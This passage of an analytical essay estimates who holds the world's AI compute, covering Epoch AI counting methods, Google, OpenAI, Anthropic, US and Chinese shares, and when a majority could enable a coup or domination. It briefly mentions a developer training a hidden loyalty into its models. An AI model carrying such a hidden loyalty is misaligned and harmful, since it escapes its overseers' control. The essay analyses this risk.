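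A share that small might be enough to seize a state. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small group with exclusive access to the best hacking or strategic AI might win in the same way, while the owners of most of the world's chips did nothing. This mainly endangers the group's own country. Other countries would still have their chips and armed forces, though Forethought thinks a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually let its leaders dominate the rest.

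### Whether rivals would combine or cut off the chips

The obvious response to a pooled Chinese project is a pooled Western one. Davidson and Hadshar, researchers connected with Forethought, examined this idea for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things as well as people can). Combining all Western compute could speed up American development and lengthen the lead over China. A longer lead might let the United States slow down later, when the risks are greatest.

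They see several ways this could fail. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing ones. China might respond by pooling its own compute, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, the home of TSMC. The American lead could end up no longer than before.

Pooling would also create the kind of concentration the majority threshold is meant to detect. With no Western competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice abuses. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies sell services based on its models, but Davidson and Hadshar argue that a project could drop those checks more easily than it could escape competition. Their best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, although they call this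 very uncertain. A country that tries to outweigh a feared rival with 10 per cent of the world's compute might therefore create a larger danger at home.

Cutting off China's supply of chips would not require a merger. The AI Futures Project estimates that American export controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. These figures imply that American companies buy about 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese ones. Astral Codex Ten cites calculations that selling advanced chips to China would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese new compute from between 10 and 30 to about two.

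An actor cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, but they soon matter less as the world total grows. By Epoch AI's count, world capacity recently grew to 2.6 times its previous level in a year. At that rate, a project that began with 10 per cent and received no new chips would have less than 4 per cent a year later. To match the rest of the world, it would then have to use its compute 25 times as efficiently, up from 9 times at the start.

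This pressure weakens once the target can make its own chips. The AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls well. Patel expects production to increase sharply as early as 2028, although with chips that do less work per watt.

### How far a small amount of compute goes

Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most leading Chinese developers have only 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity in total, though ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has significantly more. Anthropic should have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much as most of them, but Patel sees the Chinese companies as "not that far behind".

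Astral Codex Ten suggests that a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years. By that rule, a 25-fold lead would be worth 1.4 to 2.8 years, much longer than the nine months Ahmed estimates. So Chinese developers are evidently benefiting from something besides their own chips.

Part of the explanation may be that individual training runs are small. A developer with 200 megawatts could do a training run as large as Mythos's if it did nothing else for two months. It would have no chips left for the research that normally takes half of a leading company's compute. A follower can skip much of that research by using ideas that others have tested, and still more by training on their models' answers. An actor trying to dominate could not rely on copying, because nobody would be ahead of it.

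*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that restricting an actor's chips may also slow its software progress, because new algorithms require experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency improvements bring larger gains at larger scale. Efficiency had improved by factors in the tens of thousands for frontier developers, but by far less for developers of small models. An actor with plenty of chips can therefore recover from a software disadvantage more easily than one with few chips can build a software lead.

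Talented researchers could offset some of China's shortfall in compute. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that China has two to four times as much talent as the United States and concludes that it "barely even registers". In the group's own model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress by a factor of only 25. But if progress followed a simple power law up to that point, twice the talent would speed it up by a factor of 1.4, and four times the talent by a factor of 1.9. A country that sustained such a pace for several years could build a considerable software lead, provided it kept its discoveries secret.

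Patel expects the difference in chips to matter more later. As AI takes over more of the research, developers may find ways to put a larger share of their compute into training, for example through systems that keep learning after release. A run might then need gigawatts instead of 200 megawatts, and most Chinese developers could not attempt one without pooling their chips.

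## Google and OpenAI: how the choice of world total changes a company's share

The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2024. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply about 20 per cent at the end of that year and about 25 per cent at the end of 2025. Google's purchases during 2024 could explain some of the gap between the two 2024 figures. The rest probably comes from differences in which chips each group counted in its world total and to whom it attributed them.

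### How Epoch AI builds the total

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mostly from chipmakers' revenue, because few chipmakers say how many chips they sell. Nvidia reported $111 billion of revenue from computing products between February and October 2025. Epoch AI uses what Nvidia told investors to split each quarter's revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price. For example, revenue of $25 billion from H100s at $25,000 each would mean a million chips. The method gives 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips by October 2025, close to the 4 million that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced.

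Epoch AI uses different methods for other makers. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which manages their production, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by an estimated price per chip. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a number the company disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as one business, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how to separate the two. The newest version of the method adds Cambricon, a Chinese maker, using its annual report.

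The result for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's sales data run well into 2026, but its estimates of each developer's use stop at the end of 2025, and calculating a share requires both figures for the same date. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

The total covers only dedicated AI chips for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors, chips for self-driving cars and consumer graphics cards, which some people do use for AI. It also leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI thinks are few, and Nvidia chips sold before 2022. These gaps make the total too small and every share too large. If the missing hardware came to 2 million H100e, a company with 1.7 million would have 7.7 per cent of the total instead of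 8.5. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which has the opposite effect. Leaving out graphics cards is reasonable if the worry is that one actor could direct its compute to a single purpose, since nobody could easily gather millions of home computers.

Assigning the chips to owners takes more judgement. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against each company's capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Meta spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia's products than in 2024, despite the AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the 2025 figure to about 13 per cent.

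Google leads the other owners because a simpler rule credits it with every TPU. TPUs account for about 3.7 million of its 5 million H100e, and Nvidia chips for 1.2 million. If only Nvidia chips were counted, Google would have less compute than Meta. The rule will need to change because Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs of its own in 2026.

### OpenAI: chips sold or chips running

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert this into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet has roughly the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew, and divides the power by what each type of chip needs. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its part of the server and networking. A newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. This gives about 1.7 million H100e, close to a separate estimate of 1.64 million based on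 OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

These are chips that OpenAI could use at the time, whereas the 20 million includes chips still in warehouses, in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore gives two other totals. If chips take three months to install, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take six months, the total is about 12 million.

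| World total, end of 2025 | OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e | With a quarter more for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million sold | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| 16 million operating | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| 12 million operating | 14.2% | 17.7% |

The 8.5 per cent in the top row is running chips divided by sold chips, so it is too low as a share of working compute. The totals of 16 million and 12 million avoid that mismatch, but there is little evidence on installation delays. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but later that year it said weeks. Overheating racks delayed many Nvidia systems for months in early 2025.

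An average delay can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI imagines two thirds of all chips waiting a year while the rest go straight into use. The world's stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million, so 11.1 million would be running in this case, and OpenAI would have 15 per cent of them. If every chip waited a year, only 6.7 million would be running, and OpenAI's share would be 25 per cent.

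The table's last column adds the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. The power figure OpenAI has disclosed probably does not include them. Epoch AI's high estimate for these chips is a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, down from an upper bound of half in its May essay. OpenAI cannot move them to research. It received 20 per cent of the revenue they brought in until a renegotiation in April 2026, and has received none since.

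For most purposes, these chips should therefore count as Microsoft's. They should count as OpenAI's if the concern is that a developer might train a hidden loyalty into its models, because a copy running at Microsoft would have the same training as one running at OpenAI. Epoch AI's number for Anthropic does include the equivalent compute, roughly 10 per cent of its total, because Anthropic pays for it. A comparison of the two developers should either include this compute for both or exclude it for both.

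### Google: chips owned or chips used

Counting operating chips instead of sold chips hardly changes Google's share, provided that Google installs its chips about as fast as everyone else. Google owned 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold, or 25 per cent. With a one-quarter installation delay, it had about 4 million of 16 million running, which is also 25 per cent. Dividing the 5 million chips Google had bought by the 12 million in operation worldwide would give 42 per cent, which might wrongly suggest that Google was close to a majority.

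Google's share does change a great deal when the count moves from owners to users. Its chief financial officer said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, the division that serves business customers, in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, accounted for 35 per cent of the cloud half, mostly by answering requests from businesses that use its Gemini models. It attributes 57 per cent of the internal half to DeepMind, for research, training and consumer products. DeepMind's part of the whole fleet is then

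0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The two percentages involve a lot of guesswork. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses roughly 40 per cent of Google's compute. If that is right and Google Cloud takes half, at most about 10 per cent is left for everything else, including advertising. At Meta, advertising uses about as much AI compute as the frontier laboratory does. One of the published figures must be wrong, or the two may measure compute differently.

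| Use of Google's operating chips | Part of Google's fleet | Part of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and its models | 46% | 11.5% |
| Advertising and other internal uses | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Outside customers and other companies' models | 32.5% | 8.1% |
| Total | 100% | 25% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI used about the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI, although Google owned millions of chips and OpenAI owned almost none.

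### When an owner could take rented chips back

Google could increase DeepMind's share of world compute without breaking any customer contracts. If it gave DeepMind all the chips that choose advertisements and run its other internal services, that share would rise from 11.5 to about 17 per cent, but this would badly damage the business that pays for the chips. To reach 25 per cent, Google would also have to take chips that customers are renting.

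Google would normally get those back when the contracts end. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical for AI compute, and Meta's reported deal to rent from Google runs for six years. Most of the contracts are recent because the fleets have grown so quickly. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If it rented everything for five years from the day the chips came online, the owners would get back 6 per cent of that fleet by the end of 2028, 22 per cent by the end of 2029 and the remaining 78 per cent during 2030.

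Chips can change hands much faster when everyone involved agrees. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had provided nearly half of the compute available to SpaceX's own AI laboratory. SpaceX later agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, from October.

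An owner could also break its contracts and take back the chips it rents out. It runs the buildings and the machines, so it could probably put the chips to other work long before a court ordered it to stop. But it would not get the tenant's models. Google could run Gemini on the chips, whereas Oracle, which mainly rents out its AI chips, would have to find a model elsewhere. The owner would also lose the rent, and few customers would trust it again. So a large share by ownership is best read as a reserve the owner could use in an extreme case, and it is more worrying when the owner has a strong AI laboratory.

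### Other world totals and the fears they suit

Ownership is the relevant measure of the risk that an owner will refuse service, while use is the relevant measure of the risk that a developer will have an overwhelming number of AI workers. Three other world totals are possible, and they give OpenAI quite different shares.

| World total | OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | Fear it suits |
|---|---|---|
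| H100e sold, by owner | Almost none | An owner cuts off its customers or takes its chips back |
| H100e operating, by user | 11–14% | A developer runs more AI workers than anyone can match |
| Power, by user | At most 11% | An actor builds up compute faster than others can check or restrain |
| H100e in large clusters, by user | At most 27%, on an invented total | A developer trains a model that others cannot |
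| H100e used by five frontier developers | 28% | One developer leaves its direct rivals behind |

A total in gigawatts is useful because power stations and grid connections are hard to hide, but it gives the wrong share if the company's figure covers different equipment. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes servers and networking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, counting only the chips' own rated draw. Comparing the two figures directly would give OpenAI 19 per cent, which is too high. Epoch AI's work on TPUs uses a factor of 1.74 to allow for the other equipment. Applying it to all chips would raise the world total to at least 17 gigawatts and cut OpenAI's share to 11 per cent or less.

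Measuring compute by power also gives old chips too much weight. A megawatt of GB200 servers can do about 3.5 times as many operations per second as a megawatt of servers with A100s, the leading Nvidia chips of 2022. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had 74 per cent as much power as OpenAI, by OpenAI's estimate. Measured in H100e, it had 68 per cent as much compute, because it relied heavily on Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Its reported spending on compute in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, perhaps because Trainium2 is cheap and much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

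The H100e counts peak operations per second, which works best for training because, according to Epoch AI, training usually depends more on raw computing speed than on memory. Epoch AI's new inference index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, would be a better unit for assessing the fear about AI workers. The world's capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than its capacity in 8-bit operations, so an actor with the newest chips would probably have a larger share on that index than in H100e.

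A total that counts only chips suited to frontier training needs a minimum cluster size, which is another arbitrary cutoff. If the first stage of training Mythos used just under 200 megawatts, as Dylan Patel says, a site with about 195,000 H100e of Nvidia chips would have been enough. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e and Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 470,000, so both would have qualified. Neither would have qualified if training required a full gigawatt at one site. Nobody has a full list of large clusters, and the sites that Epoch AI maps hold only a minority of the world's AI compute. The table's 27 per cent assumes that 40 per cent of the 16 million operating H100e, including all of OpenAI's, are in large enough clusters.

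The frontier total is easier to calculate. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX add up to 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI has 28 per cent of this and DeepMind 26 per cent, so the two would hold a majority if they merged. By the same estimates, the merged developer would have only about 21 per cent of the 16 million H100e in operation worldwide.

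This total suits a race between laboratories, but it leaves out Chinese developers, the in-house laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon, and chips now used for other work that Google or Meta could move into the race. The five together have 38 per cent of a world total of 16 million, but 51 per cent of a total of 12 million, so whether they use most of the world's AI compute again depends on installation times.

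### A forecasting question about the largest share

The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to make the largest share checkable. Its question *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) asks for the highest share that any single organisation will hold on 1 January 2028, and the estimate from 85 forecasters is 25.4 per cent. The question fixes a date and doesn't require forecasters to guess which organisation will hold that share, but the answer could depend on how several of its other words are interpreted.

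The most important word in the forecast is "held", which can mean owned or used. Google already owned about 25 per cent at the end of 2025, so if "held" means owned, the forecast would mean almost no change in two years. If it means used, the largest user's share would have to roughly double, since OpenAI probably led with 11 to 14 per cent. Forecasters who disagree may be reading the word differently.

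"Overall compute capacity" could cover laptops, phones and games consoles as well as AI chips, which would lower every company's share. "Organisation" could mean all of Google or only DeepMind. It could also mean a government, and a national project that pooled the chips of the country's companies might then have the highest share. Epoch AI's ownership data could not be used to measure the share of such a project in China, because they put all Chinese owners in one category.

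The end-of-2027 date could apply to chips sold by then or chips operating by then. Metaculus plans to settle the question on 1 July 2028, which gives chipmakers six months to publish their sales. Counting operating chips would still require an assumption about how long installation takes. Epoch AI may also revise its estimates after July.

Metaculus could make the question more precise by asking for the largest share of H100e owned by one company and its subsidiaries on 31 December 2027, according to the Epoch AI data current on 1 July 2028. Different people could then check the answer and agree on it. But the answer would reveal little about OpenAI, which could be the world's largest user of AI compute and still own hardly any. A central forecast of 25.4 per cent also wouldn't show how likely any organisation is to exceed 50 per cent, so Metaculus would have to ask forecasters for that probability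 directly.

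## The United States: a country that may already hold a majority

No company owns much more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, but the United States as a whole probably has well over half. The usual figures, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, are for March 2025 and come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and two other institutions.

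### What the 75 per cent is a share of

Pilz and colleagues listed AI supercomputers, which they define as systems of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the largest such system at the time. They ran thousands of automated web searches, used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of possible systems, and checked the results by hand. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China. After removing planned sites, duplicates and doubtful cases, the researchers had 470 systems. They added up the performance of the systems in each country, regardless of who owned them.

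The list's compilers estimate that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The United States' 75 per cent is therefore its share of a sample. That sample contains the equivalent of about 850,000 H100 chips in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

The sample is also uneven. It includes 43 per cent of the H100s that Meta said it had, less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Removing one system, xAI's Colossus, would lower the American share from 75 to about 70 per cent. China's share rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real.

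The gap between the two countries also depends on the unit. The shares of 75 and 15 per cent are based on 16-bit operations, and on that measure the United States had 4.8 times as much compute as China. In H100e it had 7.7 times as much, probably because many Chinese systems use chips that run no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues write that the American total was almost nine times the Chinese one, but neither measure gives a ratio that high.

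Even so, the sample is good evidence of an American majority. If it covers 15 per cent of world capacity, the American systems in it make up about 11 per cent of the world total. The United States would fall below half only if it had less than 46 per cent of the capacity outside the sample. That seems unlikely, because Google, Amazon and other American companies own much of that capacity.

Pilz and colleagues could also check the Chinese figure of 15 per cent against an outside estimate. The market research firm IDC put China's total at the end of 2024 at 7.25 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, equal to about 730,000 H100s. That is roughly 11 per cent of the 6.7 million H100e in Epoch AI's count of chips sold by then, a little below the 15 per cent figure.

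People who repeat the figures often leave out what the data cover. Epoch AI's May 2025 summary refers to three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, says the United States "controls" 75 per cent, which turns a claim about where the machines are into one about who controls them. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more careful and treated the Chinese data as a lower bound. All these figures seem to come from the same sample, so their agreement does not make the estimate any more reliable.

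### Newer counts by location and owner

A count based on customs records provides better confirmation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, updated in November 2026, that combines trade data with estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips went. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records miss smuggled chips, but they don't depend on which companies announce their supercomputers. The two methods have different weaknesses, and both give an American share above 70 per cent.

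The United States has a similar share when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and xAI owned about another 3 per cent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 3 per cent of the world total, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

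The share of compute within US legal reach is larger than either the share on US territory or the share American companies own, because the government has some power over chips on its territory and some over American companies' chips elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a figure for it, but it must be at least the 74 per cent that American hyperscalers and xAI own. It could approach 95 per cent if nearly all the compute not owned by Chinese companies is either in the United States or owned by American companies.

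| Method of counting | United States | China | Does the United States have a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from a sample of supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Yes |
| Location, from customs and production data since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Yes |
| Owner's nationality, end of 2025 | At least 74% | Just over 5% | Yes |
| Legal reach, through location or owner | 74–95% | At least 10% | Yes |

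The United States would probably hold a majority even if the count included only chips that are both on its soil and owned by its companies. At most 21 per cent of the world's compute belongs to owners other than the American hyperscalers, xAI and Chinese companies. If all of those owners were foreign and kept every chip in the United States, American companies would still own 51 of the 72 percentage points of world compute located there. The real figure must be higher, since some of those owners, such as CoreWeave, are American. The two counts' dates don't match exactly, but the assumption is so extreme that this hardly matters.

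### American chips abroad and foreign chips in America

Epoch AI notes that American hyperscalers often build data centres in other countries. These count towards the US share of compute when it is measured by owner, but not by location, and they can be exposed to dangers that US law does not address. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

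The reverse case is a foreign company's data centre in America. In 2025, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, was planning a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey, which Epoch AI estimated would hold about 380,000 H100e. A count by owner would assign those chips to the Netherlands, but the American authorities would have a host government's powers over the site.

Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found similar mismatches throughout the AI industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in its map of the supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its operations is enough to establish government control.

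Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point about a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya. Kenya could tax and inspect it, or require Microsoft to work with local partners. But Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there, and a model running on the site would soon become outdated without updates from its provider. In a confrontation, the host country could probably shut down the machines more easily than it could make good use of them.

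### Whether the majority will last

Forecasters expect the American majority to continue, though the share may slip. The compute forecast behind *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts the United States at a little under 70 per cent of world compute in 2031, China at 15 per cent, Europe at about 5 and the rest of the world at 11. In a more hopeful version for Europe, an ambitious building programme raises its share to 15 per cent, and the American share falls by about 9 points to around 60 per cent.

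These forecasts measure compute in gigawatts, which makes China's share look larger because its chips need more power for the same work. The forecasters put China's current share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts and only 5 per cent in H100e. The American share in H100e could therefore be higher than the share they predict in gigawatts.

The forecast world total for 2031 is about 370 gigawatts. Other countries would need roughly 70 gigawatts more than forecast to bring the United States' share below half. The largest projects announced in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to only 24 gigawatts, and the forecast already allows for them.

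Phillips-Robins and colleagues are less confident about the American lead when compute is counted by location. They built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed of construction mattered more than energy prices or taxes. A typical American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would cost the owner more than $500 million and drop the United States from first to fifth in the ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Several American states are considering limits on new data centres, which could cause such delays. But if American companies responded by building abroad, the American share of compute counted by owner would not fall.

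Phillips-Robins and colleagues also don't regard a large American share as a danger. They worry about an authoritarian state holding a majority, and they want the United States and its allies to keep a clear lead over such states, partly so that democracies feel less pressure to neglect safety.

### Whether the United States is one actor

The majority threshold is meant to mark a danger that arises only if someone can direct a country's share of compute to one purpose. Nobody in the United States can do that at present. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compete with one another, and each decides how to use its own chips.

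The US government owns very little of the country's compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance worldwide fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to 15 per cent in 2025. The US government's Frontier supercomputer, the largest in the world until 2024, was about as fast as 14,600 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus, a private system, had 200,000 chips of that class in early 2025. Pilz and colleagues add that governments increasingly lack data on how much compute their countries contain, which would make it hard for them to take control of it.

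American companies also do things that Washington would prefer they didn't. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Under any of the counts in the table, compute that runs Chinese models can add to the American share while helping Chinese developers win customers.

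### What the government can order

In *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to transfer other companies' chips to OpenBrain. The real act gives the President less power than that story might suggest. It lets the government make a company accept a contract for national defence and fulfil it before its other orders. It also lets the President allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

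Under the act, the government could probably make a cloud company run military work ahead of its commercial customers' work, in return for payment. The government would find it much harder to claim most of the company's chips indefinitely, and the courts do not appear to have ruled on how far the act applies to AI. The original act also let the President requisition property, but that power ended in 1953.

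Two other parts of the act could help a government that wanted to pool compute. One lets it demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden relied on the act for an order that made companies report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The other part gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved plan. If the leading developers were willing, the government could set up a joint project this way more easily than by seizing their chips.

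The best-known limit on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could give a president that authority over data centres, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took. At $25,000 per H100e, half of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have cost about $250 billion for the chips alone.

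Export controls determine where chips may go, not what their owners do with them in the United States. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Officials are now considering technology that would verify where exported chips are. Pilz and colleagues point out that Washington could also refuse chips to any foreign project that threatened the US lead.

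Relaxing the controls can therefore reduce the American share. The IFP argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains with each H200, an older Nvidia chip, sent to China, because the factories could have made a newer chip instead. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between. Neither policy would let the government use the chips in American companies' data centres.

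### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A conflict over Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 tested how much a company can refuse the US government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation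 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government had leverage. It could attach an official warning to Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, and it persuaded two of the three appeal judges that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government could use the same argument against any developer that keeps control of its models after selling access to them.

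But the designation did not give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, let alone of the chips that run it. Anthropic refused the government's terms, sued, and won one of the two rulings. Most of the dispute was about models and contracts, so it is only indirect evidence about compute. Taking over data centres would be a far larger demand, and their owners would have at least as much reason to sue.

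The Commerce Department got much faster results in June, when Anthropic took two models offline within hours of receiving the department's order. The two episodes suggest that Washington can stop an AI service much more easily than it can make a company provide one on the government's terms.

### A false alarm, or a threshold for unified command

The United States had about 70 per cent of the compute in Pilz and colleagues' sample as early as 2019, and in the seven years since, no one has used the American share to overpower the rest of the world. This could mean that the majority threshold is not a very useful warning. However, AI systems could do little in 2019 compared with what they can do now, so those years are a weak test of what a majority might allow in future.

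The other reading keeps the threshold but applies it only to an actor with unified command. The United States would then be below it today, because the largest share under one management is Google's 25 per cent. This seems the better reading for the original worry about an overwhelming number of AI workers, since workers who serve competing employers do not form one force.

A government can order companies to cut off foreign customers without controlling the chips itself, so the majority threshold does not cover the danger that an actor will refuse service. To a country that depends on American AI, the United States may already look like a single actor. But the danger of being cut off does not begin at half of world compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil and think that even a single-digit share of world supply could do real harm if its host could credibly take it offline.

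If the threshold requires unified command, a government takeover of the leading companies would create a majority holder without anyone buying or moving a chip, so tracking national shares of compute would not help predict it. The early signs would be legal, such as a new law on requisitioning data centres or rapid growth in priority orders under the Defense Production Act.

The US government would need to control about 70 per cent of the compute on American soil to direct half of the world's total. If compute is counted by owner rather than location, control of three companies would be enough, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon together held about 55 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Some of their chips are abroad, where other governments could interfere, so in practice the US government might need a fourth company.

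## OpenAI and Anthropic: how fast a growing share can become a majority

A government takeover of American compute could give one actor a majority of the world's AI compute at once. A company has to reach a majority by adding chips faster than everyone else, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing. Together they used about 18 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. In August 2026, Dylan Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

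### Patel's projection

Patel starts from new supply, which he measures in gigawatts. OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with a little less, and he expects each to end the year with more than 5. He bases his 2027 forecast largely on contracts the two companies have already signed.

| Year | New AI compute worldwide | Part going to the two companies | Their gain |
|---|---|---|---|
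| 2026 | 30 GW | About 30% | 9 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 40–50% | 20–25 GW |
| 2028 | About 70 GW | 70–80% in the most aggressive version | 49–56 GW |

The last row is based on a suggestion from the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). He calculated that the two companies would have more than 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028 if each one's compute kept tripling every year. Dylan Patel thought this would be difficult, because they would have to take 70 to 80 per cent of that year's new supply. His own figures imply an even larger share. The companies began 2026 with about 3.3 gigawatts between them, so they would have 32 to 37 by the end of 2027 and would need about 90 per cent of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028 to reach 100.

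Patel expects this concentration because the two companies can outbid everyone else for compute. A megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt that serves customers. A company running freely available models on the same chips also covers its costs, but earns far less. The developer with the better model can therefore offer so much rent that a rival makes more by leasing out its chips than by using them. SpaceX has its own AI laboratory but leases compute to Anthropic and Google, for what Patel estimates is $25 million to $40 million per megawatt.

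The two companies can bid only so much. Patel estimates that only 40 per cent of a leading developer's compute serves customers, so revenue of $50 million per megawatt on that compute averages $20 million per megawatt across the fleet. A developer that paid $25 million per megawatt for all of its compute would spend more than it earned. It could pay that much for some of its chips, or use investors' money, and Patel expects revenue per megawatt to keep rising. But the bidding advantage is smaller than comparing $50 million with $15 million suggests.

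### From 20 per cent to half

Epoch AI had described the same trend more cautiously in May 2026, when it expected both companies to keep outgrowing the industry. It gave the example of two leading developers that together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute. If their compute quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's had, while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five.

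The rule behind this illustration is simple. If an actor's compute multiplies by *a* each year and the world total by *G*, a starting share *s* becomes
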